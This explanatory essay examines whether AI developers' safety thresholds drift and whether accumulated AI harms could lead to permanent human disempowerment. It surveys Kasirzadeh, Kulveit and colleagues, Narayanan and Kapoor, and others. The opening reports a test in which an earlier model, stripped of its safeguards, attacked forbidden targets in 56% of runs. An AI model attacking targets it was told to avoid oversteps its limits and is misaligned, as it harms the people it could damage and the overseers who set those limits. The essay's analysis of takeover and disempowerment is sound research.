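The break-in at Hugging Face is a recent test of whether AI companies hold their standards still. OpenAI responded by building a simulation of the situation, with tempting targets that a model was not supposed to attack. The previous model, running without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI still released Astra, which is much better at hacking, within weeks of the incident. People who think Astra is safer can conclude that OpenAI heeded the warning, while those who think OpenAI should have stopped may see a company getting used to the risk.

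### Ways to hold a standard still

Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain a danger away when it arrives. Thiokol's engineers proposed their temperature limit hours before a launch, when a delay already had consequences. OpenAI published its definition of a Critical model more than a year before it had one, and it applied the label to its own product. The framework's weakness was that it left OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient. A threshold would bind a company more tightly if it also specified the test that the safeguards had to pass.

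Publishing the reasons for each change makes it hard for standards to drift unnoticed. Fortune published critics' objections the day after OpenAI's 2025 revision. The critics could make those objections because both versions were public. OpenAI did not put persuasion back on the list, so publicity helps people notice a change but cannot be relied on to stop it.

Outside evaluators have not spent years getting used to a product, but independence alone isn't enough. NASA's external safety panel inspected the shuttle programme only infrequently. NASA's internal safety staff were always there, but they depended on the agency for money and could not run their own tests. An evaluator of AI would need a separate budget, frequent access to models, and the ability to test for problems the developer hasn't mentioned.

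**Rules that expire** unless someone renews them force a fresh decision. They suit a fast-moving technology because outdated rules lapse without a campaign to repeal them. Useful rules may lapse too. The US ban on some semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. To prevent drift, letting exceptions expire would be safer than letting protections expire. If NASA's permission to fly with damaged O-rings had expired every few flights, engineers would have had to justify it again. This would have helped only if they had compared the damage with the original design, because people can also renew an exception out of habit.

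One way to keep the baseline from moving is to judge records against a fixed year. OpenAI already does this partly. It compares how much a model helps a novice make biological weapons with how much the tools available in 2021 would help, so the help that earlier models gave doesn't become the new normal. Incident records could also use a fixed year. The OECD's public monitor sorts AI events into incidents and hazards. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), notes that the model could cause serious harm but had not been reported to do so. To check such a record for drift, researchers could remove the dates from old and new entries, shuffle them, and have people rate them all by one year's criteria. If the original labels became more lenient over time relative to these ratings, the standard has moved.

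Fixed standards can also preserve mistakes. OpenAI's first definition of Critical hacking from 2023 required a model to be able to exploit flaws in all software projects, which almost no system could do. Astra might still have qualified under a second definition, about inventing new kinds of attack, but the first would have been nearly useless as a warning, so OpenAI was right to change it. When a company revises a threshold, it could report its models' results under both versions for a few years to show outsiders whether a model became safer or only the definition changed.

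## Could accepted small harms add up to a lasting loss of human control?

Accepted small harms could add up to a lasting loss of human control, but there is little evidence that they will. Two main arguments describe how gradual change from AI could end in catastrophe, and neither depends on people getting used to harm. Getting used to harm would strengthen both arguments, because it could keep people from correcting the changes until it was too late. The danger therefore depends mostly on whether people could still reverse the changes once they noticed them.

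Both arguments are about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most earlier writing on the subject described how a superintelligent machine might suddenly take over.

### Many harms, then a shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes sudden, "decisive" risk from "accumulative" risk. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many moderate disruptions to the economy, politics and security. These systems depend on each other, so damage to one spreads to the rest and makes them harder to repair. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

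Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

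In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society fails to recover mainly because the damage reaches the institutions that would have to repair it. The argument doesn't rely on the public getting used to the harms. Kasirzadeh's image of the boiling frog suggests that people fail to notice the danger, but voters would notice losing 40% of jobs. Kasirzadeh does worry about risks that build up unnoticed, but blames experts for studying social and catastrophic harms separately.

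A simple model shows where drift would enter. Suppose AI adds *a* points of damage a year, existing damage causes more at a rate *g*, and institutions repair it at a rate *c*. If D is the total damage, then

dD/dt = a + (g − c)D

If repair is faster than spread (c greater than g), the damage levels off at a/(c − g). Otherwise it keeps growing. The table uses invented figures, with a = 1, g = 0.1 and a society that collapses when damage passes 25 points.

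| Rate of repair (c) | Damage without a shock | Effect of a sudden 10-point shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Levels off at 5 | Society recovers |
| 0.15 | Levels off at 20 | Collapse, if the shock comes after about 28 years |
| 0.05 | Passes 25 after about 16 years | Collapse, if the shock comes after about 11 years |

Drift would lower c, because people who no longer mind a harm don't press anyone to repair it. The case with c at 0.15 is the most deceptive, since the damage has almost stopped growing and everything looks stable until the shock arrives. But c could also be low because legislatures are slow or the public is bitterly divided, so Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't depend on drift. The argument requires damage to spread fast compared with repair, and nobody has measured either rate.

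Many small harms may not spread. A beauty filter can make someone unhappy without weakening power grids or elections. Visible damage also tends to prompt repair, as the protests over Grok did, whereas the model keeps c fixed. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the build-up of nuclear weapons, but the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The decline is evidence that people can reverse a dangerous build-up, though the remaining weapons could still cause a catastrophe.

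Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected. Kasirzadeh's example is Covid-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak support for the claim that the result would be permanent.

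### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen without a sudden shock. It first explains why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems depend on people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do.

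If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions stop needing people. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated security forces don't refuse orders. People might still vote and might even be richer while losing influence over what happens.

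Using one institution to control another may only move the problem from one to the other. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens avoid poverty, but they now rely for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

The answer depends mainly on whether AI will replace nearly all human labour or mostly make people more productive. If workers remain necessary, they keep their bargaining power. Labour's share of output stayed steady through a century of automation, which suggests that workers might remain necessary. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could do those too. Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone even when the teams' work reflects human values less well.

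Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice all this and still fail to stop it, mainly because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and anyone who resisted would lose out to those who didn't. This could happen even if everyone were alarmed, so their argument doesn't depend on normalization drift.

Something like drift does appear elsewhere in the paper. Kulveit and colleagues think societies need time to develop cultural "antibodies", a shared understanding of new dangers such as realistic deepfakes and enchanting AI partners. They note that some people are already trying to reduce the stigma around intimate relationships with AI. They also point out that nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people, so the problem there is the lack of a baseline to compare our own with, rather than a baseline that has shifted.

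Drift would do the most harm early on, while strikes, protests and elections still work. A public that had got used to AI making important decisions might not use these powers in time. Once a government could manage without its citizens' cooperation, their objections would matter much less.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both arguments treat the public as passive. The arguments include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI.

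Jedlička also draws on reactance theory, which holds that people who feel a freedom is under threat try to win it back. More exposure to a controlling technology could therefore make people angrier, which is close to the opposite of drift. People who fear a catastrophe could also prevent it, if enough of them act before AI becomes powerful enough to cause one. Countries with different laws and institutions will probably adopt AI in different ways, which makes a loss of control everywhere at once less likely.

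The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but think that AI surveillance and policing could suppress it. They also propose ways to intervene. The historical examples only partly support the criticism, because the machine-breakers lost and the machines spread. Resistance shows that people object, which counts against drift, but it doesn't guarantee that anything gets corrected.

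Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that past societies that corrected their mistakes may simply have been lucky. Humans could still permanently lose control over AI. The objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it doesn't settle whether resistance would succeed.

### Does slow change give institutions time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they don't mean acceptable, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that they don't mean mundane or predictable either. Still, Watters (2026) notes in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that the word has rhetorical force. Calling something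 normal can imply approval, so the label itself might make AI seem more acceptable.

They argue that better AI methods do not change society by themselves. Companies first have to build useful products, and then people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. On this view, institutions have time to respond, and companies have a reason to keep AI under control because unreliable systems are bad for business.

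Narayanan and Kapoor share Kasirzadeh's concern about gradual harm, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They call such risks extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". They also think Kasirzadeh relies too much on cyberattackers and other villains, since ordinary capitalism could do a lot of the damage.

Their optimism doesn't extend to military AI, and they accept that regulators could act too late if people adopt AI very quickly. Their adoption figures come from 2024, and the share of American adults using ChatGPT has almost doubled since then. Using a chatbot is very different from letting AI make decisions about medical treatment or bank loans, but the essay's figures are no longer a good guide to the pace of adoption. Narayanan still defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), "unless and until" there is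 a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors.

If the drift hypothesis is right, nobody protests against slow harm, because people's sense of what is normal shifts with it. Extra time to respond helps an institution that measures harm against a fixed standard, but it may not help one that waits for complaints.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept part of Kulveit and colleagues' case. They write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a person who has to approve every decision an AI makes either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They recommend audits, real-time monitoring and automatic shut-offs instead. These may well work better, but people would still have to want and pay for them after years without a disaster.

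### Could people turn back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and they must have no realistic way of ever regaining it. The second condition is much harder to meet, and it matters for iterative deployment because a company can learn from a mistake without being able to undo it.

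Social media shows that norms can reverse after more than a decade. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and Instagram launched in 2010. In December 2025 Australia began requiring major platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts, and a few months later Zuckerberg defended beauty filters in a California court. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests this took so long because it is very hard to prove that a social media feed caused someone's unhappiness, whereas it is fairly easy to blame a car for a crash.

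The reversal is partial, since adults can still use social media as much as they like, and it came too late for people who had already grown up with social media. But parents, courts and legislatures were still able to act. Four things could make that harder with AI.

#### Dependence

People may come to rely on AI too much to give it up. There is reasonable evidence of this for individuals, such as the protests from users when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The evidence for whole societies is mostly analogy. Jedlička points to Britain's railways, where a law set a standard track width in 1846 and later choices had to fit it. People whose jobs or businesses depend on AI might also defend it politically and make further dependence seem normal. But societies can give up a technology even when doing so is expensive, as countries did with leaded petrol after building their cars and refineries around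 it.

#### Lost skills

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance (2026)* describes a vicious circle. Human judgment looks slow and expensive, so institutions hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice, so their judgment gets worse and the next handover becomes more reasonable. In the end nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline could start before AI can do the job, because people won't spend years learning a skill they expect to become worthless.

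These are arguments rather than measurements. Even solid evidence that some professionals had lost skills wouldn't show that a society couldn't train new professionals, though training them would become much harder once nobody was left to teach those skills.

#### Models trained on shifted opinion

If people came to tolerate a harm, their writing would reflect it, and later models trained on that writing might pass the tolerance on. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes a similar loop for language, "recursive semantic normalization", in which chatbots suggest phrases, people adopt them, and institutions put them into templates and marking schemes. What has become familiar then starts to seem appropriate. Millions of people use the same few models, so they may all move in the same direction.

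Small changes could add up. Suppose a fixed set of phrases that AI favours replaces 2% of the wording in some field each year, and these phrases stay in use. After 34 years, about half the wording would come from that set (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50).

There is good evidence only that AI has changed people's choice of words. Researchers estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. In an experiment that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, people who wrote with a model designed to favour one side of a debate shifted their own views as well. But such studies usually last a single session, and there is no evidence yet that AI has changed the concepts that whole communities use. Even changes in wording can reverse. The word "delve" became much less common in scientific abstracts after people learned that ChatGPT used it often.

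#### Concentrated power

The evidence is strongest here, though it is indirect. A few companies increasingly dominate the computing power, data and expertise needed to build the leading models. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This is a real precedent for what could happen when a government no longer needs people's work. However, Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Countries that strengthen their institutions before AI makes them rich may be able to stay democratic too.

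The obvious remedies conflict with each other. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, governments can watch them more easily, but those companies gain even more power. Releasing models openly spreads the power, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Testing whether a way back exists

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence using measures such as labour's share of the economy or the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. These figures could show that people were losing influence, but not whether they could get it back. Organisations could test that more directly by regularly doing some of their work without AI, as hospitals practise for power cuts. If a tax office could no longer assess a return by hand, this practice would reveal the problem while there were still people who could teach its staff.
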